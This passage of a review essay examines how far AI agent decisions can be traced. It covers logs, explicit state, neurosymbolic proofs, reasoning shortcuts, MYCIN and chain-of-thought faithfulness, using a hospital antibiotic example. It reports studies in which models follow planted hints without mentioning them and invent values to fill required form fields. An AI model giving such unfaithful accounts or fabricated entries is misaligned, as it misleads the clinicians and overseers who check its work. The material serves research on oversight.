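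Replay of this kind reproduces the original run, but it does not show that the model would choose levofloxacin again tomorrow. The causal chain also has a gap, because event 7 can be traced to a rule and a laboratory result, but event 4 can be traced only to a model call. The log can contain the full prompt and answer without explaining why the model wrote "amoxicillin".

A reviewer can also copy the log up to some event, change something and let the agent continue, which Nakajima calls a fork. If the reviewer changes the clearance from 35 to 60, the levofloxacin draft in event 6 might pass. But the new figure also changes the prompt, so the model has to answer again and may write different drafts for unrelated reasons. Rerunning only the kidney rule on the stored draft shows more clearly whether the clearance made the difference.

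Nakajima demonstrates the system on investment research, with 671 events and 103 model calls, and does not claim that it makes agents more accurate. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that structured traces help people or programs find faults. They planted a fault in one of three components of an agent's memory and asked a judge to name the component. The judge was right in 13.0% of cases when it saw only the outcome, 37.0% with the raw transcript and 64.8% with a structured trace. A judge that always named the same component would have been right in 33.3% of cases.

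The trace helped most with detecting omissions. When a fault kept the agent from retrieving an instruction it needed, the transcript showed no sign of the fault. The judge found none of these faults without the trace and 38.9% with it. The tasks came from customer service. Even with the best record, over a third of the verdicts were wrong.

### How well agents keep track over long tasks

Agents that rely on a growing transcript lose track of the current state. Badhe and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash manage a simulated warehouse with 500 shelves. Over 10 steps, it scored 0.90 with a full transcript and 1.00 with explicit state only. Over 200 steps, the scores were 0.74 and 0.94. An agent with both the state and the transcript scored 0.88, so old text seems to hurt performance even when the agent also has a current record. When someone secretly moved an item, agents with a transcript kept acting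 on the old location for five to eight turns, while the agent with only explicit state corrected itself as soon as an alert arrived.

Explicit state does more than shorten the prompt. In the 100-step version, a transcript cut to about the same length scored 0.18, against 0.94 for explicit state. Mehrotra and colleagues isolated the cause more directly by withholding a stored value that a later step needed. Four models averaged 11.3% accuracy on those steps. Restoring the value raised this to 100%, while an irrelevant value of the same length gave 0%. Labelled fields also beat free-text notes by 25.9 to 33.0 points.

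Yu and colleagues tested agents that handle returns and exchanges for a simulated shop, and raised the success rate from 58.1% to 82.0% by adding a verified list of goals. Software marked a goal as done only after the shop's database confirmed the change. Without any such memory, the agent often got the customer's agreement and then did nothing. In 42% of the episodes that required a change to the database, it made none. But the list's fields and checks came from repeatedly fixing earlier failures on the same kind of task, and the untrained starting version gave no measurable improvement, so adding a store is evidently not enough if it has the wrong fields.

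In the same study, a component that audited the agent's claims after the fact rejected 172 unsupported ones, but removing it did not measurably lower success because the agent had already acted by then. A check this late can still improve the record, but it does not stop a wrong order.

The gains in clinical diagnosis are smaller. In *Beyond Memory*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents maintain a list of entities, their states and their relations, each with a source and a confidence level, together with what the agent still had to find out. Compared with using the plain transcript, this raised accuracy on ClinDiag, a diagnostic test, by 5.3 to 6.1 points in three models. With one of the models, GLM-5.3, none of the four other memory systems tested beat the transcript. In a test on diagnosing software faults, the method used about five times as many tokens as the transcript did.

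### A tracker that blocks early diagnosis

Srivastava, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested a much simpler record in *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination*. Their tracker has one true-or-false field for each item in OLDCARTS, a checklist clinicians use to take the history of a symptom. The items are onset, location, duration, character, aggravating or alleviating factors, radiation (whether a pain spreads), timing and severity.

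1. A language model in the role of a nurse asks the patient one question at a time and tags it with a field, such as "Onset".
2. Software finds the tag and sets that field to true.
3. When the nurse model announces that it is ready for diagnosis, the software counts the true fields. If there are fewer than eight, it blocks the handoff and returns a list of what is missing.
4. Once the case passes, a second model reads the conversation and lists possible diagnoses.

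A second mechanism measures how far repeated diagnoses disagree. The diagnosing model answers five times with some randomness, and a smaller model groups labels that mean the same thing, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". If a share *p*ⱼ of the labels falls into group *j*, and there are |*C*| groups, the semantic entropy is

*H* = −(1 / log₂|*C*|) Σⱼ *p*ⱼ log₂ *p*ⱼ.

A value of 0 means complete agreement, and 1 means the labels are spread evenly over the groups. The system flags the case for a supervising model if the value is above 0.5.

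The test used 150 cases from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Llama 3.1 70B played each patient using a case description hidden from the nurse model, which started with only the main complaint. A judge model counted a case as correct if the true diagnosis matched any label the system had produced.

| Condition | Mean fields marked, out of 8 | Diagnostic accuracy |
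|---|---|---|
| No gate, one diagnostic sample | 2.40 | 38.0% |
| Gate, one diagnostic sample | 6.41 | 32.7% |
| Gate, five diagnostic samples | 6.67 | 49.3% |

The full system gained 11.3 points over the baseline, but the gate by itself lowered accuracy by 5.3 points, a drop of eight cases that could be chance. The whole gain came from adding the five samples, which raised accuracy by 16.6 points. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the two mechanisms work best together, since repeated diagnosis makes better use of a full history. Their experiment cannot establish this, because no condition combined five samples with an open gate.

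A simpler explanation for the gain is that five samples give five chances to name the right diagnosis. The entropy score cannot explain it, because the evaluation left out the supervisor that was supposed to act on the score. The score would also have done little to distinguish between cases, because with a mean of 0.93 and a maximum of 1, at least 85% of them must have exceeded the threshold. Fuller histories were associated with lower entropy, but the correlation (*r* = −0.181) accounts for only about 3% of the variation.

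The system also went on to diagnosis after 15 turns even if fields were missing, so the gate was less strict than its rule and the average stayed below eight. The software marks a field as soon as the nurse model asks the question, before the patient replies, so "Radiation: true" means only that the nurse asked whether the pain spreads. Far more topics came up with the gate than without it. A reviewer can use the tracker to confirm which ones, but the patient's symptoms are recorded only in the transcript.

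### Wrong, stale and guessed entries

Explicit state can reliably store a false entry, and in a hybrid agent the language model often writes the entries. Software can confirm that a clearance is a number in a plausible range, but it would still accept 53 if the model wrote that instead of 35. Later steps then use the wrong value. In one 64-step run, Mehrotra and colleagues counted 19 errors at steps where an input was missing and 26 more at steps where the agent correctly processed a wrong earlier result. The agent made no independent calculation errors, and a trace of those 26 steps would show the correct operation each time.

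Models can also delete true entries. Badhe and colleagues ran the warehouse for 100 steps with Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model. It scored only 0.42, and 68% of its failures came from overwriting or dropping existing fields. An event log would at least preserve the old value and record when it disappeared.

An entry may be out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier fact without contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg, then asks for help with the week's commute. The best model tested answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. On a strict version of the test, *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) reports that repairing the draft answer raised the score from 0.686 to 0.736. The hospital equivalent is an order for tablets that stays active after a surgeon writes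 that the patient must not swallow anything. An expiry time on each field would catch an old kidney result but not the tablet order.

A model may fill required fields with guesses. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, showed 13 models a social media post with thousands of likes but no visible replies, and asked about the mood of the replies. GPT-5.5, since superseded, invented an answer in 2% of trials when it could write prose, and in 100% when it had to fill in a form with a required field for sentiment. Ten of the 13 models invented an answer every time with the form. Telling the model not to infer sentiment made no difference for four of the six models given this instruction. *Padding to k* (2026) found a similar effect with lists. Most models made their lists longer when a form required a minimum number of items.

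Adding "insufficient evidence" as a permitted value reduced GPT-5.5's rate of invented answers to 0%. It helped the nine open-weight models much less, and they still invented answers in at least 60% of trials. None of these inputs was clinical, and the same model could behave differently from one subject to another, so a hospital would have to test its own forms.

The antibiotic record should therefore distinguish "no allergy", "allergy unknown" and "nobody asked". *ExtractBench* (2026) similarly distinguishes a field with a value, a field deliberately left empty and a field missing from the output, and it counts invented values and omissions as separate errors. The OLDCARTS gate has no such options. If a case description does not mention whether the pain spreads, the simulated patient may make up an answer. The study scored the final diagnosis, not whether the patient's answers matched the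 description.

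## What logic can and cannot guarantee about a trace

A store can hold false entries as well as true ones. A rule engine also derives conclusions from its entries, and anyone can check the derivation. Much of the claim about traceability depends on this. *Neurosymbolic AI for Safe and Trustworthy High-Stakes Applications* (2025), for instance, calls symbolic representations "inherently interpretable" and credits hybrid systems with transparent decision traces. Logic supports some of this, but less than "inherently interpretable" suggests.

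### The case for a proof

In the antibiotic log, the rule engine rejected the first draft, amoxicillin. Its derivation has four lines:

```
1. allergic(patient, penicillins)                       chart
2. member(amoxicillin, penicillins)                     drug list
3. allergic(P, F) and member(D, F) -> forbidden(D, P)   allergy rule
4. forbidden(amoxicillin, patient)                      from 1, 2, 3
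```

The engine matches the first two lines to the conditions of the allergy rule, fills in the placeholders and adds the conclusion. These steps are the computation itself, not an account written afterwards. The test of true traceability in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) is whether the reasoning steps are a by-product of the computation. Popular tools for explaining neural networks, such as LIME and SHAP, fail this test because they fit a simpler model around one of the network's predictions and report how that model behaves.

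A simpler model used to explain a network will sometimes give the wrong reason unless it matches the network everywhere, in which case it could replace the network. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that developers should build models that are interpretable from the start. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and expresses doubt that any high-stakes decision needs a black box.

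That argument supports interpretable models more clearly than it supports hybrids. A model that works from a table of laboratory values can be interpretable from end to end. A hybrid agent that has to read a doctor's notes still needs a language model, which is a black box, so Rudin's argument covers only the interpretable component that comes after it.

Still, given the same facts and rules, the engine will derive the same conclusion next year on a different computer. A reviewer can show that the rejection depended on the allergy by deleting the allergy from the facts and seeing that the engine no longer derives the rejection. Guo and colleagues describe a similar test for a program that identifies birds from named features. If the program has the wing colour wrong, an auditor can correct that one fact and have the program classify the bird again.

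Developers can also check rules before any patient arrives. If a set of rules depends on ten yes-or-no facts, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible cases, and a program can check them all to confirm that the rules never permit a forbidden drug. Guo and colleagues consider comparable proofs intractable for neural networks the size of modern language models.

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) places systems on a scale of assurance, from networks that need external validation to systems whose design rules out violations. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which searches for mathematical proofs, comes close to the strong end because the proof checker Lean verifies its output.

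The same paper acknowledges that AlphaProof cannot explain why it proposes a particular lemma. This hardly matters in mathematics, where a valid proof makes a theorem true no matter how it was found. It matters more in prescribing. The rules fully explain why an order was rejected, but only partly explain why the agent chose an order, because several may satisfy every rule. A proof that levofloxacin is permissible, for example, does not explain why the agent chose it over another permissible drug.

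### False premises in valid proofs

A valid proof guarantees a true conclusion only if its premises are true. Suppose an order depends on five facts that a language model extracts from a patient's notes. The model gets each fact right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that all five are true is 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904, so about 9.6% of the proofs rest on at least one false premise, even though they are valid.

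In general the share is 1 − *p*ⁿ for *n* facts with accuracy *p*. With ten facts it rises to 18.3%. Bringing it down to 1% with five facts would require an accuracy of 99.8%.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a model that opens the wrong chart may get all five facts wrong. The share of traces containing a false statement must lie between 2%, if the errors always occur together, and 10%, if no two ever do, so the independent case is close to the worst. Not all of these traces lead to harmful orders. A kidney result misread as 34 instead of 35 will usually lead to the same dose.

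Even advocates such as Guo and colleagues rate verification as low when a neural network supplies the facts, because nobody can guarantee that the network will recognise a feature in every case. They still rate traceability as high.

The best argument for a proof is that it shows a reviewer where to look. A patient's chart may hold thousands of entries while the proof uses only five, and a pharmacist can compare those five with the notes. This works only if each fact is linked to the original words in the notes. A link to a code in a medical vocabulary is not enough, because the system may have matched the words to the wrong code.

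A system can also include its uncertainty in the conclusion. DeepProbLog, a language that combines neural networks with logic programs, treats each network output as a fact with a probability and adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of facts that support a conclusion. If the order above needs all five facts, the result is 0.904 instead of just "valid", and the agent could refer any order below 0.95 to a doctor. The number is only useful if the network's probabilities match its actual error rates.

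### When the symbols mean something else

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reasoning shortcut" for a model that gives accurate answers and obeys its rules but attaches its symbols to the wrong things. When misread facts lead to wrong answers, people have a chance to notice the misreading, but a reasoning shortcut can leave every answer right.

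Their main example is a self-driving car. A neural network looks at a dashcam image and reports whether it contains a pedestrian and whether it contains a red light. The rule is to stop if either is present and otherwise to go. Developers usually train such a system only on the final answers, "stop" or "go", because labelling every object in every image is expensive. Suppose the network learns the two symbols the wrong way round:

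| In the road | Network reports | Action | Reason in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go (correct) | Correct |
| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stop (correct) | Wrong |
| Red light only | Pedestrian | Stop (correct) | Wrong |
| Both | Both | Stop (correct) | Correct |

No test of the car's actions can distinguish this network from a correct one, even if it covers every combination. But when a pedestrian steps out at a green light, the trace lists a red light as the reason for stopping. The car makes no visible error, so it doesn't help here that, as Guo and colleagues argue, an auditor can trace any error either to the network's perception or to a rule.

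The fault appears when engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, which is allowed to pass a red light in an emergency if nobody is in the way. A pedestrian steps into the road, the network reports a red light and no pedestrian, and the ambulance drives on.

The same fault affects formal verification. Engineers might prove that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true, but in this network the symbol tracks red lights, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the car will stop for people.

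A hospital system could fail in the same way. Suppose developers train a network only on whether pharmacists withheld a drug. Either an allergy or poor kidney function can justify withholding it, so the network might swap the two symbols. If it did, and the hospital later added a rule permitting a reduced dose for patients with poor kidney function, the system would give the drug to allergic patients.

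### Why more data does not solve the problem

Let *f* be the network that turns an image *x* into a combination of symbols *c*, and let β be the rules that turn *c* into an answer. Training compares only β(*f*(*x*)) with the correct answer. If two different combinations, *c* and *c*′, give the same answer (β(*c*) = β(*c*′)), a network that outputs *c*′ whenever *c* is true scores just as well as a correct one.

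A function is injective if it never gives the same output for two different inputs. Marconato and colleagues show that if the rules are not injective, even unlimited data cannot guarantee that training finds the right network. Most safety rules are not injective, since they reduce many situations to a few actions.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to count the possibilities. Let *g* be the true combination of symbols and α a mapping from true combinations to reported ones. The mapping fits the training data perfectly if β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the data.

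In the car example, "neither" must map to "neither", because no other combination leads to "go". Each of the three combinations that lead to "stop" can map to any of those three. That makes 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts. One shortcut is the swap, and another maps all three "stop" combinations to a red light alone.

Some tasks force the network to learn the right symbols. Suppose it reads two handwritten digits separately, in the same way, and the training labels give only their sum. With enough varied examples, it must read the digits correctly, because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on all have different sums. If the labels instead give only whether two binary digits differ, the network can read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still answer correctly every time.

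Even for sums, the guarantee is loose. With two digits, the bound on the error in reading the digits grows with the square root of the answer error. An answer error of 1 in 10,000 therefore limits the reading error only to about 1 in 100, times a constant.

In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues find many cases of shortcuts in research benchmarks but say it is difficult to gauge how often they occur in real applications. They also point out that shortcuts do no harm if users want only accurate answers that comply with the rules, on the task for which developers trained the system. Shortcuts remain a problem for users who also need a truthful trace.

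The theory applies less directly to an agent built on a language model. The model learned the phrase "allergic to penicillin" from ordinary text, not from a rule engine's verdicts, so a wholesale swap seems unlikely. The ambiguity could return if developers trained the model further by rewarding it whenever the rule engine accepted an order. An order that passed because the model misreported the allergy would earn the same reward as one that passed on an accurate report.

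### Finding and removing shortcuts

Developers can look for shortcuts before training. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, ask how many ways of assigning labels to the network's outputs satisfy all the rules. The task is free of shortcuts if only the intended assignment satisfies them.

In one example, four outputs should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, in that order. The rules require the first and last to add up to 3, and the middle two to add up to 3. If each digit is used once, eight ways of assigning digits to outputs satisfy the rules. Two remain once a person specifies that the second output means 1. Also specifying that the first means 0 leaves only the intended assignment.

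A quick test for shortcuts is to swap two labels and see whether the rules still hold. If they do, there is a shortcut, but there may be one even if no swap works. For example, suppose three outputs must each be one higher than the last, counting 0, 1, 2 and then 0 again. The intended assignment is (0, 1, 2). No swap of two labels satisfies the rules, but the shortcuts (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) do.

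The full check is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. On eight benchmark tasks it nevertheless took about half a second at most, although the program stopped counting at 10,000 shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcuts by fixing the meaning of one symbol at a time. These are five of the tasks:

| Task | Symbols | Shortcuts found | Symbols fixed to remove them |
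|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Math (digits) | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd (digits) | 10 | 35 | 2 |
| Kandinsky (visual logic) | 8 | At least 10,000 | 8 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | At least 10,000 | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | At least 10,000 | Not achieved |

The counts for the last three tasks come from only two to eight made-up examples each, so a full training set might leave fewer shortcuts. Even so, the repair for BDD-OIA is discouraging, because it fixed the meanings of all 21 symbols by hand and the rules contributed nothing to them.

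The failure on SDD-OIA is harder to interpret. Takemura and colleagues connect it to the mathematical difficulty of finding the smallest repair. But under their definitions, fixing all 21 symbols must leave only the intended assignment, so the failure probably reflects how the repair program worked rather than a task that was impossible to repair.

Other remedies change the training. Applying the counting method from 2023 to the car shows how much each one achieves:

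| Added to training | Mappings left | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 | "Stop" and "go" labels |
| Reconstruction of the scene from the symbols | 6 | An extra component that rebuilds the scene |
| The ambulance rule as a second task | 4 | Examples of emergencies covering every combination |
| Labels for pedestrians | 4 | People to label pedestrians |
| Labels for pedestrians and red lights | 1 | People to label both |

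Reconstruction prevents the network from assigning the same symbols to two different scenes. This removes 21 of the 26 shortcuts, but the swap survives because it gives every scene a different set of symbols. The ambulance rule removes the swap and has the same effect as labelling pedestrians, since in an emergency only a pedestrian makes the car stop. The red-light symbol can still be wrong when a pedestrian is present.

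Experts, where available, can also add rules, provided the rules do not exclude the intended meaning. Processing each symbol separately works well for two digits in two pictures, but a dashcam image is not already divided into separate parts for pedestrians and traffic lights. Marconato and colleagues found no widely applicable recipe in 2023, and the 2026 overview still describes finding an effective remedy without expensive labelling as an open problem.

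An easier option is to detect the ambiguity and record it. Developers can train several networks and compare their symbols. If every network stops the car but their symbols give different reasons, developers can mark the reason as undetermined in the trace. People can also check a sample of the symbols directly. A hospital would compare extracted facts with the notes even when the final order was right, because reviewing only wrong orders would miss shortcuts that led to correct ones.

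### A valid derivation from the wrong rule

A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from a rule, but not that the rule expresses what it was meant to say. The driving example shows how easily a rule can differ from its intended meaning. In the 2023 paper, the rule is "pedestrian or red light ⇒ stop". The 2026 overview uses "⇔", meaning that the car must stop if, and only if, there is a pedestrian or a red light. Both are reasonable translations of "stop for pedestrians and red lights". But a car that never moves satisfies the first version, and the second allows the car to go whenever there is no pedestrian or red light, even if a tree has fallen across the road.

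Missing information causes similar trouble. Suppose a hospital's policy is to reduce the dose for patients with poor kidney function, and a programmer writes a rule that clearance below 50 requires a reduced dose. If the rule engine treats any unlisted fact as false, a patient who has had no blood test does not meet the condition, and the engine allows a full dose without any error in the derivation. Whoever wrote the policy probably assumed that someone would do the test first but did not write that down.

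The logical content of MYCIN's rules did not capture all of their meaning. Clancey found that the order of a rule's conditions sometimes mattered a great deal, because it determined which questions the program asked first. For example, a rule writer could put a condition about age before one about alcoholism so that the program would not ask whether a small child drank.

The numbers attached to MYCIN's conclusions also had a meaning that was not obvious. One rule gave *E. coli* a value of 0.4 as a possible cause of meningitis. In such causal rules, the value generally combined how likely a cause was with how important it was to consider when choosing treatment. An auditor who read 0.4 as a probability would misunderstand the trace even though it was accurate.

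Clancey (1993) observes in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that the meanings of concepts also tend to broaden as people add rules to a rule base, and he doubts that careful design can prevent this.

A pharmacist can read an explicit rule, test it on awkward cases and have it changed, and Guo and colleagues note that the change can take effect without retraining the network. This is the usual argument for explicit rules, and a good one, but it assumes that someone notices the error. Until then, a mistranslated rule affects every patient it covers. Test cases generated from the formal rule will not reveal the error, so someone has to write the tests from the original policy.

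### Steps without reasons

Even a correctly translated rule may not include its justification. The best-known example from MYCIN is the rule against tetracycline for young children. Clancey's paper also shows what happens when a user keeps asking for reasons.

The program asks whether a patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The user types WHY, and the program replies that the answer will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. To a second WHY, it replies that this will help determine whether the patient has received corticosteroids. A third WHY leads to the rule that if a patient with bacterial meningitis is taking corticosteroids, there is evidence for *E. coli* and two other kinds of bacteria.

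All three replies are accurate, but none includes the fact that steroids weaken the immune response, which means normally harmless bacteria in the body can cause an infection. Without that fact, a doctor cannot judge whether the rule still applies to a patient who took a low dose for two days.

Some of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical reason. The program tried the rules for a goal in the order people had entered them. If it asked about alcoholism before steroids, that might only be because someone had entered the alcoholism rule first.

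The obvious remedy is to store the reasons for each rule. Clancey proposed adding the causal argument behind it, the categories its concepts belong to, and the strategy that determines when to consider the rule. A modern hospital could also attach a guideline, an author and a review date to every rule. This is much easier with explicit rules than with a neural network's weights, which contain no separate rule to annotate.

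The rule engine does not use a rule's justification note when it derives a conclusion, so a valid proof is not evidence that the note is right. In the 1970s, Clancey and the rest of the MYCIN group saw these notes as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. By 1993, he saw them as design rationales, which help later readers understand why someone wrote a rule and how to improve it, but do not prove the rule correct.

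### Rules that people cannot read

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) challenges the assumption that some kinds of model are inherently interpretable. According to *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019), Lipton's criticism covers rule-based systems and decision trees, and he argues that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

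*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a decision tree that has to learn whether *y* is greater than *x*. Decision trees normally compare one measurement at a time with a fixed threshold, so the tree must approximate a diagonal line with a staircase. On a unit square, the best staircase with *n* equal steps misclassifies an area of 1/(4*n*), so a staircase with 25 steps still misclassifies 1% of the square.

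A doctor can ask in one sentence whether today's creatinine is higher than yesterday's. A decision tree would need dozens of rules about particular values to make the same comparison. Each decision would be traceable and deterministic, but according to the paper, such rules are no more informative to a person than the weights of a neural network.

Short lists can mislead too. Suppose a hospital applies these rules in order and stops at the first that fits:

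1. If the patient is allergic to quinolones, refer to a doctor.
2. If clearance is below 50, give levofloxacin every 48 hours.
3. Otherwise, give levofloxacin every 24 hours.

For a patient with a clearance of 35 and no allergy, the trace might record that rule 2 applied because clearance was below 50. This is not a sufficient reason, since an allergic patient with the same clearance would go to a doctor, so the explanation must also include the absence of an allergy. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) makes this point about ordered rules in general, and shows that a rule may also list an unnecessary fact, because another rule would have given the same answer without it. The trace then directs the reader's attention to the wrong thing.

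Software can solve part of this problem. Takemura and colleagues point to research that uses constraint solvers to find a minimal set of facts sufficient for a conclusion, so a reviewer could see the relevant facts without reading the whole rule base. Rudin's argument also still holds, because it calls for models that people can understand, not for rules regardless of their size. Lipton's objection carries considerable weight against a rule base covering every drug in a hospital, but little against a guardrail with 20 short rules.

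Readability also depends on the reader. Guo and colleagues call the symbolic stage of a hybrid system a "glass box", which suggests that transparency is a property of the design. Clancey's 1993 notes use the same phrase but treat transparency as a relation between a design and the practices of a community. Clancey's view fits the hospital better. A pharmacist who works with the dosing rules every day may understand a trace at once, while an outside investigator sees only codes and thresholds. Logic cannot establish whether reviewers make better decisions with such a trace, so that has to be tested by experiment.

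### The five questions

By construction, a symbolic component answers only some of the questions that a reviewer might ask about the antibiotic order:

| Question | Answered by construction? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | In part | The derivation covers only the component's own steps, and the software still has to save it |
| Can it be replayed? | Yes, for a deterministic rule check | Replay needs the stored facts and the same version of the rules |
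| Which input and which rule produced the decision? | Yes for a rejection, in part for an order | The model's choice among permitted drugs remains unexplained, and a symbol may not mean what its name suggests |
| Were the inputs true? | No | Someone has to compare them with the patient or the original record |
| Why is the rule right? | No | People have to record the reason and keep it up to date |

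## How far an agent without rules can be traced

A rule engine's partial answers to the five questions are an advantage only if an agent without one answers them less well. Suppose the hospital removes the rule engine from its antibiotic agent, leaving a language model with access to the chart, the laboratory results and the ordering system. A reviewer would still have a log of what the agent did, the reasoning the model wrote, and any documents it cited. Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity.

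### Logs of prompts, tool calls and results

Ordinary software runs the agent's tools, so it can record every prompt, request and result whether or not the agent has rules. For the antibiotic order, the log would show that the agent read the allergy entry, received a clearance of 35 and ordered levofloxacin every 48 hours. It would lack only the rule engine's verdicts. Such a log shows what happened about as well as a hybrid agent's log does, and someone can check the recorded inputs against the patient's records.

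Many logs contain much less. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) generated 216 faulty runs of a simple workflow. In each run, one component selected a valid reference to the wrong record, every later step worked correctly, and a final check found the mismatch. Five language models read the logs and tried to identify the step that introduced the fault. With full logs, they succeeded in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases, depending on the model. When the logs contained only the fields that map directly onto two common logging standards, the models still detected almost every failure but found its source in at most 0.5% of cases.

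When Zhu and Pu removed only the record of which reference each component had selected, no model found the source of any fault. This is partly because the experiment used pairs of faulty runs that look identical without that record, so even a perfect reader could only guess between two steps. But a hospital could face the same problem if an agent opened the wrong patient's kidney result, because every tool call would succeed and a log of tool names and statuses would look normal.

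Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, used 220 real failures from three agent systems that did web research and software repair. Experts labelled the component responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. A language-model agent then searched the logs for both:

| What the log contained | Component found | Step found |
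|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No task description or system configuration | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to the steps | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Rerunning the system from suspect steps raised the best step score only to 33%. The last row resembles an earlier result by Zhang and colleagues, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recounts. In that study, which used logs from 127 multi-agent systems, the best automated method found the decisive step in 14.2% of cases.

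Chen and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. But the task is hard for people too. The experts' first labels for the decisive step agreed only moderately well (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). A run can have hundreds of steps, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls tracing such runs by hand prohibitively expensive and prone to inconsistency. A rule engine's rejections would give a reviewer places to start, though the log would be no shorter.

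Even a complete log does not show why the model wrote a particular order, and the hybrid agent's log has the same gap.

### Whether written reasoning reflects the decision

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text seems to make the decision traceable, because it gives an account of which inputs mattered and why the model made its choice. Experiments are needed to test whether the account is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually determined the answer.

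One kind of experiment removes something the reasoning relies on and checks whether the answer changes. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 MedQA questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model wrote up to five steps and quoted the words in the question that supported each step. The researchers then blanked out the material for one step at a time and asked again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps.

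This is weaker evidence against the reasoning than it looks. Exam questions often contain several signs of the same disease, so hiding one leaves the others. As *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out, the test cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one that other text duplicates. If a chart mentions a penicillin allergy twice, deleting one mention doesn't change the answer, even though the allergy rules out the drug.

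Removing steps lowered overall accuracy by one to five percentage points, yet Afolabi and colleagues conclude that it helped more often than it harmed. They compare the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong, and each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers to begin with.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six mostly small or older models and found that removing a cited clinical concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. The more consistently a model answered a question, the less its cited concepts seemed to matter. They suggest that a consistent answer may come from a stable shortcut. Chance could also produce this pattern, because they count any changed answer as proof that the concept mattered, and an unstable answer may change no matter what is removed. *From Plausible to Actionable*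 (2026) warns against judging faithfulness from single runs for this reason.

How much a model relies on its written reasoning depends heavily on the task. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed steps from the reasoning of 16 models. OpenAI's o4-mini needed 74% to 88% of its steps on five of six tasks, but only 24% on MedQA. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, but that a model may keep writing long after its answer is settled. A model probably needs no written steps to avoid amoxicillin for a patient with a penicillin allergy. It may well need them to calculate a clearance from age, weight and a blood test, but a pharmacist can check that calculation without trusting the model's account.

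Planted hints give clearer evidence. Afolabi and colleagues added a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer, and the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Accuracy fell by at least 65 points, so the hint determined many of the answers. Yet the explanations from ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude's mentioned it only about half the time. In a hospital, the hint might be a referral letter that recommends the wrong drug.

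In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Depending on the model, they acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it changed their answer. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a reviewer who sees only the answer, as may happen with a closed model, would miss most of them. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that developers have reasons to withhold the raw reasoning, including that competitors could train on it.

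Agents are also harder to trace because they receive most of their information through tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's leanings, such as political views, placing the same text either in the user's message or in a tool's result. Among answers that followed those leanings, the reasoning recorded a decision to do so less often when the information came from a tool. This held for every model, with gaps of 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models to name the source of everything they used did not reliably help. Models may report clinical facts, such as an allergy entry, more openly than political views, but an agent would also receive those facts through a tool.

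Written explanations are not worthless, however. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether they help an observer predict what a model will do next. In one task, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. Other models then predict its answer for a similar patient who differs in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. If *A*₀ and *A*₁ are the two accuracies, the score is

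(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀),

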